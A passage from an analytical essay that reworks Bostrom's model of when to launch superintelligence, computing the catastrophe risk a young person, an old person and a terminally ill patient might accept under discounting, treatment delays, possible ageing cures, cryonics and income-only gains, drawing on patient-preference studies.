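| Discount rate of 3% | 15% | 84% | 97% |
| Both | 11% | 75% | 93% |
| Both, with life after AI twice as good | 47% | 85% | 96% |

Curvature of this size matters much less than discounting. With curvature but no discounting, a 1,400-year life is still worth almost 14 times as much as a 40-year one. As the exponent varies from 0.65 to 0.85, the discounted breakeven stays between 10% and 13% for the 20-year-old, 70% and 79% for the 85-year-old, and 90% and 95% for the patient. Curvature also has a modest effect on timing, lengthening the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 when Bostrom's average person faces a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

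### From decades to centuries

Nobody has ever chosen between living 60 years and living 1,400, so the power function extrapolates from preferences about ordinary lifespans to far longer ones. It implies that doubling a lifespan from 700 years to 1,400 multiplies the value of a life by the same factor as doubling it from 30 to 60.

A curve that levels off could describe ordinary choices about as well as the power function. Suppose the value of T years is proportional to 1 − e^(−0.02T). Both curves make 20 years worth 60% of 40 years. Ten years are worth 36% of 40 under the power function and 33% under the levelling curve, and 60 years are worth 135% and 127%. Differences this small would be hard to detect in a survey. However, a 1,400-year life is worth 14 times as much as a 40-year one under the power function and only 1.8 times as much under the levelling curve. The 20-year-old's breakeven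 risk is 90% under the power function and 30% under the levelling curve, while the 85-year-old's is 98% and 89%.

Bostrom repeats his calculations with a levelling curve of the same kind and gets broadly similar launch dates. This check is weaker than it seems because he applies the curve to years he has already discounted. In his main comparison, a successful launch is worth about 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years, no more than an ordinary lifespan. He acknowledges that using the curve can lead to much more cautious results when the discount rate is low and life after AI is much better.

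Applying curvature to discounted years may also count impatience twice. The exponents describe how people value undiscounted years, so a person who cares less about later years will already have a lower exponent. For lifespans that are certain, the levelling curve above is identical to a 2% discount rate with no curvature. A 3% rate without curvature makes 20 years worth 65% of 40, more than the 60% that the power function gives. Discounting alone could therefore explain all the curvature in this range. If so, the discounted breakeven should be 15% instead of 11% for the 20-year-old, and 84% instead of 75% for the 85-year-old.

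Very short remaining lifespans may also need separate treatment. In Miyamoto and Eraker (1988, summarised by Healthcare Economist), about a quarter of subjects would not give up any time for better health when they had only a short time to live. A person's last year may therefore be worth more to them than a curve fitted to lifespans of decades implies.

### Whole lives and average lives

Bostrom treats each extra year of life as worth less than the one before, counting only the years a person has left. The count could instead start at birth. An 85-year-old would then be choosing between a total life of 91 years without the launch and a gamble on 85 years if the launch kills them or 1,485 if it succeeds.

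Without discounting, the whole-life version gives breakevens of 92% for the 20-year-old, 99.3% for the 85-year-old and 99.9% for the patient, if the patient is 50. Discounting remaining years at 3% while counting past years in full lowers these to 13%, 84% and 97%, close to the results of discounting without any curvature. Counting past years matters most for the 85-year-old, whose breakeven would otherwise be 75%. Six more years add little to 85, so the value of each extra year hardly declines over them. Whether past years should count depends on what makes a life go well, which the measured exponents do not settle.

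Bostrom also applies the curve to the average discounted lifespan. Strictly, it should be applied to each possible lifespan, since two people with the same average can face very different gambles. This hardly matters for the three people, because a life averaging 1,400 years is nearly always long enough to provide most of its possible discounted value. Applying the curve to each lifespan gives discounted breakevens of 11%, 76% and 93%.

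The shortcut fails when a successful launch might not help a given person. If the 20-year-old has a one in ten chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise keeps the same 60, the average is 194 years. Applying the curve to that average gives a breakeven of 58% without discounting. Applying it to each of the two possible lifespans and then averaging gives 48%, because someone who values each extra year less than the last prefers a certain 194 years to a small chance of 1,400. The second method is therefore the right one for anyone who expects unequal access to the new medicine.

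### A limit on useful years

One forum reader asked which of Bostrom's models represents people who place almost no value on significant life extension, who the reader thought were the majority. None does so directly, but the formula can be modified to include a limit. For someone who values each of the next 100 years equally and any later years not at all, the breakeven risk is 1 − L0/100 if a successful launch guarantees those 100 years. That is 40% for the 20-year-old, 94% for the 85-year-old and 99% for the patient.

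A limit of this kind makes age important again even without discounting, because a 20-year-old can already expect 60 of the 100 useful years. Allowing for the 7% of people who would die in the first century after a successful launch lowers the 20-year-old's breakeven risk only from 40% to 38%. Unequal access lowers it far more. If the 20-year-old has a one in ten chance of the long life, a successful launch is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 useful years, and the breakeven risk is about 6%. Applying the limit to the average of 194 years, rather than to each outcome, would wrongly leave it at 40%.

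Bostrom discusses a stricter limit, which he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad for a person, but living much beyond 70 adds little, just as pouring into a full cup adds nothing. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but the limit on the full cup view would still be about 70.

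On the strict version, a 20-year-old has 50 useful years ahead. They can expect to live about 47 of them at US death rates, or about 49 after a successful launch. The breakeven risk of catastrophe is only about 4%, because a launch puts nearly all of those years at risk to gain two. If the launch also made life twice as good, the breakeven risk would be 52%. Bostrom accepts that the view would make the best launch date significantly later, partly because an early catastrophe would stop young people from living out their useful years. The view would also strengthen young people's claim to priority if policy favoured the worse off.

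For the 85-year-old, the result depends on whether years after 70 add little or nothing. If they add nothing, the six years at risk and the 1,400 on offer have no value, and the person has no self-interested reason to care whether anyone launches AI. If each one adds even 1% of the value of an earlier year, the breakeven returns to 99.6%, because the same weight applies to the years at risk and the years on offer. The full cup view therefore makes the question less important to the 85-year-old without making the gamble worse.

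That 1% weight also raises the 20-year-old's breakeven risk from 4% to 24%, because a successful launch would add so many years after 70 that even at this weight they would be worth more than 13 full years. At a weight of 10%, the breakeven is 74%. Someone who thinks that later years add "little" therefore has to specify how little to work out what risk a young person should accept.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the ills that usually come with it. Extra years can look unappealing at 85 because they tend to bring illness, pain, loneliness and dependence on others. If AI restored people and their friends and families to youthful health, he sees no reason why further years would stop being valuable after the first 70. He adds that even under present conditions, old people often value their remaining time highly. For example, the hospital patients aged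 80 and over refused to trade much of it for better health.

This is a good argument against putting the limit at 70. It is weaker against a limit of several centuries, because the patients were deciding about months of life and there is no evidence from anyone who has lived that long. Discounting also limits the value of extra life. At 3% a year, further life of any length is worth at most about 33 undiscounted years of the same quality. This limit is counted from today rather than from birth, so the 85-year-old has as much to gain from a new life as the 20-year-old, and much less to lose.

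## Terminal illness and the time cures would take

The terminally ill patient has had the highest breakeven in almost every comparison so far, but only because the comparisons assume that new medicine arrives on the day of the launch. In Bostrom's models, everyone's death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. But he thinks AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to cut mortality quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. Superintelligence might shorten both steps, but someone with a year to live can't wait long for either.

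### The breakeven with a treatment lag

Suppose treatment reaches a person d years after a successful launch. Until then they live at their old death rate, and they benefit only if they are still alive at the end. The breakeven becomes

x = 1 − L0/(A(d) + S(d) × V).

A(d) is the value of life during the lag, S(d) is the chance of surviving it, and V is the value of life after treatment. With discounting, A(d) and V are measured in years discounted to today, so V shrinks as the lag grows. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400-year life is worth 32.6 discounted years if it starts now and 28.0 if it starts in five years.

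With a constant death rate, the patient has a 0.7% chance of surviving a five-year lag. That chance of 28.0 discounted years adds only 0.19 to the 0.97 discounted years the patient would have had anyway. The breakeven risk is therefore about 16%, compared with 97% when treatment is immediate.

The 85-year-old has a 43% chance of surviving the five-year lag, so a successful launch is worth 3.2 discounted years during the lag and 12.2 after it. Without a launch, the person can expect 5.1 discounted years, so the breakeven catastrophe risk is 67%. For the 20-year-old, who is sure to survive the lag in this version, the breakeven stays at about 15%. The next table shows other lags at the same discount rate.

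| Treatment lag | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 84% | 97% |
| 1 year | 15% | 82% | 92% |
| 2 years | 15% | 78% | 81% |
| 3 years | 15% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 years | 15% | 67% | 16% |
| 10 years | 15% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 20 years | 15% | 10% | Almost zero |

The patient's breakeven falls below the 85-year-old's when the lag exceeds about 2.2 years, and below the 20-year-old's just after five years. The 85-year-old's breakeven falls below the 20-year-old's at a lag of about 17 years. A short prognosis raises the acceptable risk only when the patient has a real chance of outliving the lag.

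The lag also weakens the patient's reasons for launching now rather than later. If the catastrophe risk from a launch falls by 5% a year, a five-year lag lowers the highest risk at which the patient would favor launching now from 92% to 15%. For the 85-year-old, that limit drops from 67% to 53%, and for the 20-year-old it stays below 1%.

### A 0.7% chance of 1,400 years

Without discounting, the patient's breakeven risk of catastrophe is still 90% if cures take five years to arrive. The patient has a 0.7% chance of surviving that long, and multiplying this by the 1,400 years a survivor could expect to live gives an average of 9.4 years, more than nine times what the patient has now.

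Suppose a million such patients accept a 90% risk. The launch kills 900,000 of them immediately. The other 100,000 remain ill, and about 670 survive long enough to be treated. These 670 gain about 940,000 years in total, slightly more than the 900,000 years that the dead lose. Each patient accepts a 90% chance of losing their last year in exchange for about a 1 in 1,500 chance of a very long life.

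Someone who values every year equally, however distant, has no consistent reason to refuse. Few people do, and small departures from this change the breakeven risk a great deal. A discount rate of 1.5% lowers it to 28%. Even without discounting, the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom takes from health economics lowers it to 59% if applied to each possible lifespan. When treatment was immediate, the same curvature left the patient's breakeven risk above 99%.

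The result also depends on how many patients outlive their prognosis, which an average of one year does not show. A patient who was certain to die within a year would gain nothing from a cure that arrived in five years. If 5% of patients survived five years and then had about another year left, the breakeven at a 3% discount rate would be about 58% rather than 16%. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide for a real patient, who would learn more from the share of people with the same diagnosis who are still alive when treatment might arrive.

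### How long the lag might be

The best-known argument that cures would come soon after advanced AI is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His main reason is that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, drive most progress in biology. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

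Amodei expects cures to take time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, experiments often have to follow one another, and human studies can take years or decades. He accepts that a project such as curing a cancer may have an "irreducible minimum" duration, however intelligent the researchers are. He also expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by improving the trial system. Even on his forecast, some treatments would presumably come in the first year and others in the tenth, so a patient's wait would depend on the disease.

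His essay also describes a smaller gain in life expectancy than Bostrom's. In a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, he suggests that life expectancy might double to 150. For a patient who is now 50, with a five-year lag and a 3% discount rate, this lowers the breakeven risk only from 16% to 15%. Without discounting, the breakeven risk falls from 90% to 39%.

In a later interview, Amodei speculated that better drugs would cut clinical trials to about one year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to find out. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI might raise that share, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait to see how the disease progresses.

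Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, where tests on rats predict human results unusually well. About 84% of large final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to compare the groups. She acknowledges that trials can stop early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but does not consider this a general solution.

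Trials can finish sooner if they measure a biological marker that predicts the outcome, such as bone density instead of fractures. Amodei and Teslo favour this, and AI could help find such markers. But researchers must first show that a marker predicts what happens to patients. Teslo says the effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, funding was weak and the regulatory process was slow.

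Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* adds that much of the data AI would need does not exist yet. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from a large, clean collection of structures that biologists had already worked out. No similar collection exists for cancer, which is over 200 different diseases. The article also notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market. A Moderna cancer vaccine that some people in Silicon Valley in 2026 credited to AI entered human trials in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

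These critics are persuasive about the next few years, but we can't tell from today's drugs what a superintelligence could do. It might design treatments whose effects are obvious within weeks, and governments might accept less proof. Still, a one-year lag would have to cover discovery, testing, manufacturing and delivery. The disagreement matters a lot to the patient, whose breakeven risk is 92% with a one-year lag and 16% with a five-year lag, but hardly at all to the 20-year-old.

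For a patient with little time, the shortest possible lag matters more than the average. The forum model *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* assumes an average of five years between AGI and the end of ageing, with an 18% chance of success within the first year. If all cures followed that pattern, the patient's breakeven at a 3% discount rate would be 84%. If instead no cure could arrive for three years and the average wait after that was two more, the overall average would still be five years, but the breakeven would be 33%. One commenter called the model's assumption "extremely wild", arguing that experiments on ageing require people to age.

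A lag also changes who benefits from faster development. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), Tristan Harris describes the "invisible graveyard", an argument for speed that counts the people an earlier cure would have saved. If a treatment arrives five years after launch, launching today instead of next year saves people who would otherwise die between five and six years from now. Most of them are probably not terminally ill today, and most people who are would die in either case.

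### Fast and slow diseases

Patients described as terminally ill have very different prognoses. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch, 1998) puts median survival without treatment at about four months once the cancer has spread. At a constant death rate, 12.5% of such patients would be alive after a year, 1.6% after two years and about 3 in 100,000 after five. With a 3% discount rate, these patients' breakeven risk of catastrophe is 89% if cures take one year, 50% if they take two and 0.2% if they take five.

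Ordinary treatment can therefore be worth more to these patients than the months it adds. Chemotherapy at the time raised median survival by up to three months. An increase from four months to seven would raise the chance of surviving a two-year lag from 1.6% to about 9%, and the breakeven from 50% to 77%. One patient whom Silvestri and colleagues interviewed said he would accept chemotherapy for a single extra week, in case somebody discovered a cure in that time.

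A slow neurodegenerative disease leaves more time. Suppose a person with one has an average of eight years left and, for simplicity, a constant death rate. They have a 54% chance of surviving a five-year lag, and their breakeven is 65%. Even with a ten-year lag, their breakeven is 46%, far above the cancer patient's.

Survival may not be enough if the disease destroys memories or abilities before treatment arrives. Bostrom imagines medicine that regrows the neurons an Alzheimer's patient has lost, but new neurons might not restore what the old ones stored. S(d) should then be the chance that the patient survives until treatment arrives and can still be restored. If treatment could restore only half of the patients alive after five years, the breakeven would fall from 65% to 48%.

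The speed of a disease also affects how soon a cure could arrive. Researchers can tell within months whether a drug keeps people with a four-month prognosis alive, but they may need years to tell whether a treatment slows a ten-year decline. Teslo expects investment to favour diseases with quick, clear results, including many cancers. According to a 2015 study she cites, regulators accepted short-term markers in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

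Ageing is her extreme case, because proving that a treatment prevents deaths or prolongs healthy life could require following many people for decades. The 85-year-old might therefore wait longer for a treatment than the cancer patient. If a cancer cure took two years and a treatment for ageing took 20, the breakeven risks would be 81% for the patient and 10% for the 85-year-old.

The patient needs a cure for their disease before they need a treatment for ageing. If a cure after two years gave a 50-year-old patient 30 more years of ordinary life and nothing else, the breakeven risk would still be 71% at a 3% discount rate. Curing one disease would usually help the 85-year-old less, because they are at risk from many others.

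Early access to experimental drugs could shorten the lag further. Suppose the patient could try a drug one year after the launch, with a 10% chance of a cure, and reliable treatment would still take five years. The breakeven risk would rise from 16% to 57%. If the drug also killed one in five of those who took it, the breakeven would fall only to 55%, because most of them would otherwise die before the reliable treatment arrived.

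Whether patients could get such drugs depends partly on regulators. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without separate approval from the national regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States. Amodei has called for regulators to approve highly effective treatments faster. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from an investor's newsletter called The Century of Biology, mentions a man who set out to cure his own cancer and raises the question of how others could do the same, but one case is weak evidence about most patients' chances.

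### What old and ill people accept

The formula assumes that people with less time left will accept worse odds. Studies of patients only partly support this, and none of the studies involved a gamble like an AI launch.

Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 patients at four academic medical centres for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*. Bostrom cites the study for the patients' reluctance to give up time for better health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet on average the patients equated a year in their current health with 9.7 months of excellent health, implying a quality weight of 0.81.

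Patients varied widely around the average. About 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health, which implies a weight of 0.04 or lower. With a five-year lag and a 3% discount rate, the 85-year-old's breakeven risk is 67% at full quality, 72% at the average weight and 98% at a weight of 0.04. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk a particular old person should accept.

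About a fifth of the people who spoke for the patients underestimated, by three months or more, the value the patient placed on a year. Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times that people may adapt to illnesses they would once have thought unbearable. The study included only patients who could take part in an interview and understand the question, so it may have missed many of the sickest.

Other samples give lower weights. In *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010), a national sample of older Americans equated ten years in imperfect health with 6.9 in perfect health. That would raise the 85-year-old's breakeven to 76%. The longer period may explain part of the difference, since people can give up distant years, which they already value less. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a review of studies on age and health preferences, includes one Dutch study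 in which older people gave up fewer years and another that found no significant relationship with age.

Cancer patients face choices closer to the AI gamble, because they can accept serious harm now for a chance of a longer life. Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, questioned 100 people with newly diagnosed solid tumours at a London hospital and 100 matched people without cancer. The researchers described two hypothetical courses of chemotherapy, one with severe side effects and one with mild, and asked what benefit would make each worthwhile.

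| Smallest benefit that justifies severe side effects (median answer) | Patients | People without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure | 1% | 50% |
| Extra life | 12 months | 24 to 60 months |
| Chance of relief from symptoms | 10% | 75% |

The smallest chance of a cure offered was 1%, and 53% of the patients would have accepted the severe treatment for it, compared with 19% of the others. That 1% is close to the terminally ill patient's 0.7% chance of surviving a five-year lag, so real patients take chances that small seriously. This does not mean they would accept a 99% risk of death. When chemotherapy fails, the patient has suffered side effects but usually still has some time to live, whereas a failed launch ends that time at once.

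A difference in remaining life doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the people without cancer were asked to imagine being ill and so, in principle, faced the same choice as the patients. They may have misjudged what they would want. If so, a healthy 20-year-old's guess about what they would choose when dying is weak evidence. Doctors and nurses also wanted larger benefits than the patients did, although only 30% of the nurses and 37% of the radiotherapists replied.

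Patients may also come to favour whatever treatment they expect to have. In *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer*, women who were due to have chemotherapy wanted a median benefit of 1% to accept it, while those who were not wanted 12%. The gap remained in later interviews. Slevin and colleagues recruited people referred for possible chemotherapy, who may already have been inclined to accept it.

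Patients who had already had treatment were less enthusiastic. Silvestri and colleagues interviewed 81 people who had received chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer and asked what they would choose if they were an imagined patient with four months to live. The median patient wanted at least 4.5 extra months in return for mild side effects and nine for severe ones, which included a 1% chance of death from the treatment. Only 22% chose chemotherapy for three extra months, but 68% would have taken it to relieve symptoms even if it added no time.

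Side effects may have made these patients more cautious. However, half of Slevin's patients answered the questions again three months into treatment, and their answers did not change significantly. The studies also asked different questions, since only Slevin's included a chance of a cure. Silvestri and colleagues suggested that a small chance of a large gain might have produced different answers from an average gain of a few months.

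*Palliative chemotherapy or best supportive care* followed patients facing a real choice between the two, and 68% of the 140 interviewed initially favoured chemotherapy. Another 39 eligible patients were too ill to take part, so the study provides the least evidence on those with the shortest life expectancy.

Silvestri's older patients tended to demand more extra life before they would accept severe side effects. One woman refused chemotherapy even for 24 extra months, saying she had lived a full life and wanted nothing to spoil the time she had left. A formula that counts only years would imply that she had little to lose, although she was protecting the quality of her last few months.

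## If ageing could be treated without superintelligence

All the breakevens so far assume that, without superintelligence, people keep dying at today's rates. This hardly matters for the 85-year-old, because six years is too short for medicine to change much. But the 20-year-old's 60 years run until 2086, so their breakeven assumes that medicine won't get any better at keeping people alive in all that time.

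Official life expectancy figures rest on the same assumption. McPhillips (2026) explains in *US life expectancy on track to reach record high* that they are a snapshot of death rates in a single year. A cohort life table instead follows people born at the same time, such as today's 20-year-olds, until the last of them dies. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) note in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that statisticians can rarely build one entirely from observed deaths, because it takes so many years of data.

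### A chance of treatment in 40 years

Let q be the chance that in 40 years, medicine developed without superintelligence can offer the same 1,400-year life as a successful launch. At recent US death rates, about 89% of 20-year-olds live to 60, and on average they live about 38.5 of the 40 years in between. If the treatment arrives, a 20-year-old who turns down the launch can expect

38.5 + 0.89 × 1,400 ≈ 1,285 years.

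If it never arrives, they can expect 60. The now-or-never breakeven becomes

x = 1 − [(1 − q) × 60 + q × 1,285]/1,400.

As q rises from 10% to 50%, the average life without a launch rises from about 182 years to about 672, and the breakeven falls from 87% to 52%. The table also includes the case where the treatment could arrive in only ten years.

| Chance of treatment without superintelligence | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
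|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 10%, in 40 years | 87% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 25%, in 40 years | 74% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 50%, in 40 years | 52% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 10%, in 10 years | 86% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50%, in 10 years | 48% | 88% | 99.9% |

The 85-year-old would have to live to 125 to benefit from a treatment that took 40 years, but has almost a one in four chance of living long enough to benefit from one that took ten. The date makes little difference to the 20-year-old, who will probably be alive either way. A 40-year-old has roughly a 60% chance of reaching 80, so a 50% chance of treatment in 40 years lowers their breakeven risk from 97% to about 67%.

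Whether this changes the 20-year-old's decision depends on how dangerous they think a launch is. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, they should refuse if q is above about 7%. At a 50% risk, q would have to be above 52%, and at a 20% risk, above 87%.

Discounting makes the possible treatment less important because its benefits start so late. At a 3% discount rate and actual US death rates, the 20-year-old's breakeven is 17% with no chance of treatment, 16% when q is 10% and 10% when q is 50%.

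The treatment also matters less to somebody who can choose a later launch. With no prospect of treatment, a 20-year-old who faces a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year should wait about 34 years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,220 years. If there is an even chance of treatment after 40 years, they should wait until then and accept a launch only if the treatment hasn't arrived. That raises their life expectancy by only about 25 years, because the risk of a launch would have fallen to 6% by then.

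### How Bostrom models falling death rates

Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough, especially against ageing, could push the best launch date back considerably. People's life expectancy would rise as soon as they could foresee the breakthrough, even before it arrived. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, by which time safety research would have made the risk very small. He calls this a bargain, because the chance of dying during the wait would be no higher than over ten years at present death rates.

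If a breakthrough cut the death rate to a tenth after five years, the risk of dying during a 50-year wait for the launch would equal the risk over 9.5 years at the full rate. Bostrom's average person would have a 21% chance of dying during the wait, compared with 71% without the breakthrough. The 20-year-old would have about a 3% chance. The 85-year-old would have an 80% chance, and more than half of that risk would fall in the first five years. About 1 in 13,000 terminally ill patients would live to see the launch. If a launch today carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, the 85-year-old and the terminally ill patient should still want it.

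Bostrom also calculates how long to pause if everyone's death rate changes when superintelligence becomes available. The next table shows his results for a case in which safety research is very fast at first and slows to 2% a year after about six years.

| Risk when superintelligence becomes available | Death rate doubles, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, 1.5% discount rate |
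|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

He considers the effect of lower mortality fairly limited at the 3% discount rate, partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because the discount rate still applies. Waiting normally harms his average person in two ways, through a 2.5% yearly chance of dying and a 3% yearly loss from impatience, and the breakthrough removes only the chance of dying.

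In the last two columns, a successful launch would not lengthen anyone's life, because people would already have the death rate it would bring. Someone who cared only about how long they lived should then refuse a launch, however small the risk. In Bostrom's model, a launch still becomes worthwhile eventually, because he assumes that life afterwards would be twice as good and that people are impatient for it. He adds that a launch could be worthwhile even if people had stopped dying altogether.

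If such a treatment were available immediately and worked for everybody, age would no longer affect the breakeven. If quality of life were also the same before and after a launch, the breakeven would be zero for all three people. An immediate treatment therefore closes the gap between young and old, while one that is decades away widens it.

### How likely a treatment is

One reader of the forum version objected that Bostrom considers eight scenarios for safety research and three discount rates but never estimates the chance of defeating ageing without superintelligence. The reader called this a glaring omission in a paper that stresses how many people die every day, and thought the analysis really took the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family".

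The criticism is right about the now-or-never model, whose 97% figure is calculated with q set to zero. The remark about age is also closer to the truth than it sounds, because the 2.5% yearly death rate Bostrom gives his average person is that of an American in their early seventies. But a higher q would change little for the old and the ill, and would add little to the long wait that already suits a healthy 20-year-old.

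In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best timelines. He said technical progress had been slow so far, and that it would be hard for expensive treatments to have a large effect worldwide. He gave no probability. In the paper, he says a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

Recent trends in life expectancy offer little support for a high q. US life expectancy fell during the pandemic to its lowest level since 1996 (*Life Expectancy in the United States Returns to PrePandemic Levels*), then recovered to a record 79 years in 2024 (KTVU, *U.S. life expectancy reached new high in 2024*, 2026). The age-adjusted death rate fell by another 4.6% in 2025, with decreases in every age group, according to provisional figures in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026).

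Most of this is recovery, since McPhillips reports that the 2025 rate was only about 4% below the 2019 rate. She also reports that a sharp fall in drug overdoses probably explains much of the latest improvement. Overdoses still killed about 70,000 people in 2025, but that is only 2% of all deaths, so preventing more of them can't extend most lives by much.

A 4% fall in six years is about 0.7% a year. If death rates at every age kept falling at that pace, the 20-year-old would gain roughly four years of life. This would hardly change the breakeven risk against a 1,400-year life, but if a successful launch offered only 80 years in total, the breakeven risk would fall from 25% to 20%. At this pace, it would take more than 350 years for the death rate of 60-year-olds to fall to that of healthy people in their early twenties, and more than 50 years even at the exceptional pace of 2025.

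These trends cannot rule out a breakthrough, because one would not show up in them until it had happened. If the effect were large enough, trials would not necessarily take the decades that Teslo fears for ageing treatments. If a drug slowed the yearly rise in death rates by 90% and researchers gave it to half of a group of 70-year-olds, about 9.7% of the treated people would die within five years, compared with 11.9% of the others. A trial with about 6,600 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the drug slowed the rise by only 10%, the trial would need more than 400,000 people. Forty years is plenty of time to test a treatment strong enough to matter here, but finding one is the harder problem.

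Narrower AI tools might help treat ageing. One forum reader called the choice between building superintelligence and giving up hope of ambitious medical progress a false dichotomy, since AI can be useful without being autonomous or fully general. Bostrom also sees some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research. But as Transformer pointed out, no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market, so there is still little evidence of a large effect.

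If these tools do matter, the 20-year-old has a strong interest in how people restrict AI. Suppose a permanent ban on superintelligence also stopped the development of medical AI and so lowered q from 50% to 10%. The 20-year-old's life expectancy under the ban would fall from about 672 years to about 182. Bostrom similarly thinks pauses should come as late as possible, partly so that medicine can benefit from better AI first.

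Such systems could also raise death rates. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, autonomous drone swarms and major wars, and thinks any sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be a rise. A war or an engineered pandemic could kill people long before new medicines reached most patients. The 20-year-old would lose most from this, because their present death rate is so low. An extra 1% yearly chance of death would multiply the 20-year-old's death rate by more than ten but raise the 85-year-old's by only about a tenth.

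### Cryonics

A treatment in 40 years cannot help people who die before then, unless somebody can preserve them. Cryonics means storing a person's body or brain at a very low temperature after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Several forum readers complained that Bostrom's paper leaves it out. One pointed out that his argument for gambling on AI becomes a good argument for cryonics if you replace the risk of catastrophe with the risk that cryonics fails. Cryonics is the better gamble in this comparison, because someone who tries it after dying naturally gives up none of their remaining years and puts nobody else in danger.

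Let c be the chance that cryonics eventually gives a person the 1,400-year life. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, revival has to come from some other technology. Turning down the launch is then worth L0 + c × L1 years, and the breakeven is

x = 1 − L0/L1 − c.

A 20% chance of revival lowers all three breakevens by 20 percentage points, to 76% for the 20-year-old, 79.6% for the 85-year-old and 79.9% for the patient.

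Revival is more plausible if a later superintelligence does it. Cryonics then makes waiting less harmful, because a person who dies before the launch still has some chance of benefiting from it. The next table gives the highest risk at which each person should want a launch today, if the risk falls by 5% a year and they don't discount.

| Chance that cryonics works | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Terminally ill patient |
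|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 76% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 75% | 95% |
| 20% | Almost zero | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | Almost zero | 50% | 50% |

The patient's threshold falls the most because they can wait in cryonic storage. After a century, the risk of a launch would be close to zero, so the patient's chance of a long life would be about c. They should therefore refuse any launch today that is less likely to succeed than cryonics. The 20-year-old has little need for cryonics because they will probably live long enough to see a safer launch.

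These figures assume that the patient loses nothing by spending a century in storage. If a 3% discount rate applies to that time, the threshold for a patient with a 50% chance of revival is about 76% instead of 50%, and the best wait is about 15 years. It is unclear whether the rate should apply, because the patient would not experience the delay.

Bostrom replied that there is a "somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough, and that this may have been true for decades. He sees the main obstacles as social, since hardly anyone signs up and revival would cut people off from the lives they knew. Low uptake is a good reason to leave cryonics out of a population average, but not for a particular patient to ignore it, because they can sign up even if nobody else does.

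Even if preservation works well, someone must reach the patient soon after death, the storage company must survive until revival is possible, the technology must work, and whoever controls it must choose to use it on the patient. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of success, c would be about 24%; at 50% each, it would be about 6%, which would barely change the patient's willingness to accept a launch today.

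## If the gain is income instead of longer life

Advanced AI might make people much richer without making them live longer. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), models such a case, in which AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but has a one-time chance of killing everyone on the day it launches. For most of the preferences he considers, the acceptable risk is far lower than when AI brings a very long life. It also varies with age differently, because faster growth takes decades to make a large difference and the young have the most decades left.

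### What a year of life is worth

Jones measures how good a year is by its utility, which rises with consumption (what a person spends on goods and services). Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the curvature γ sets how quickly the additions shrink:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1.

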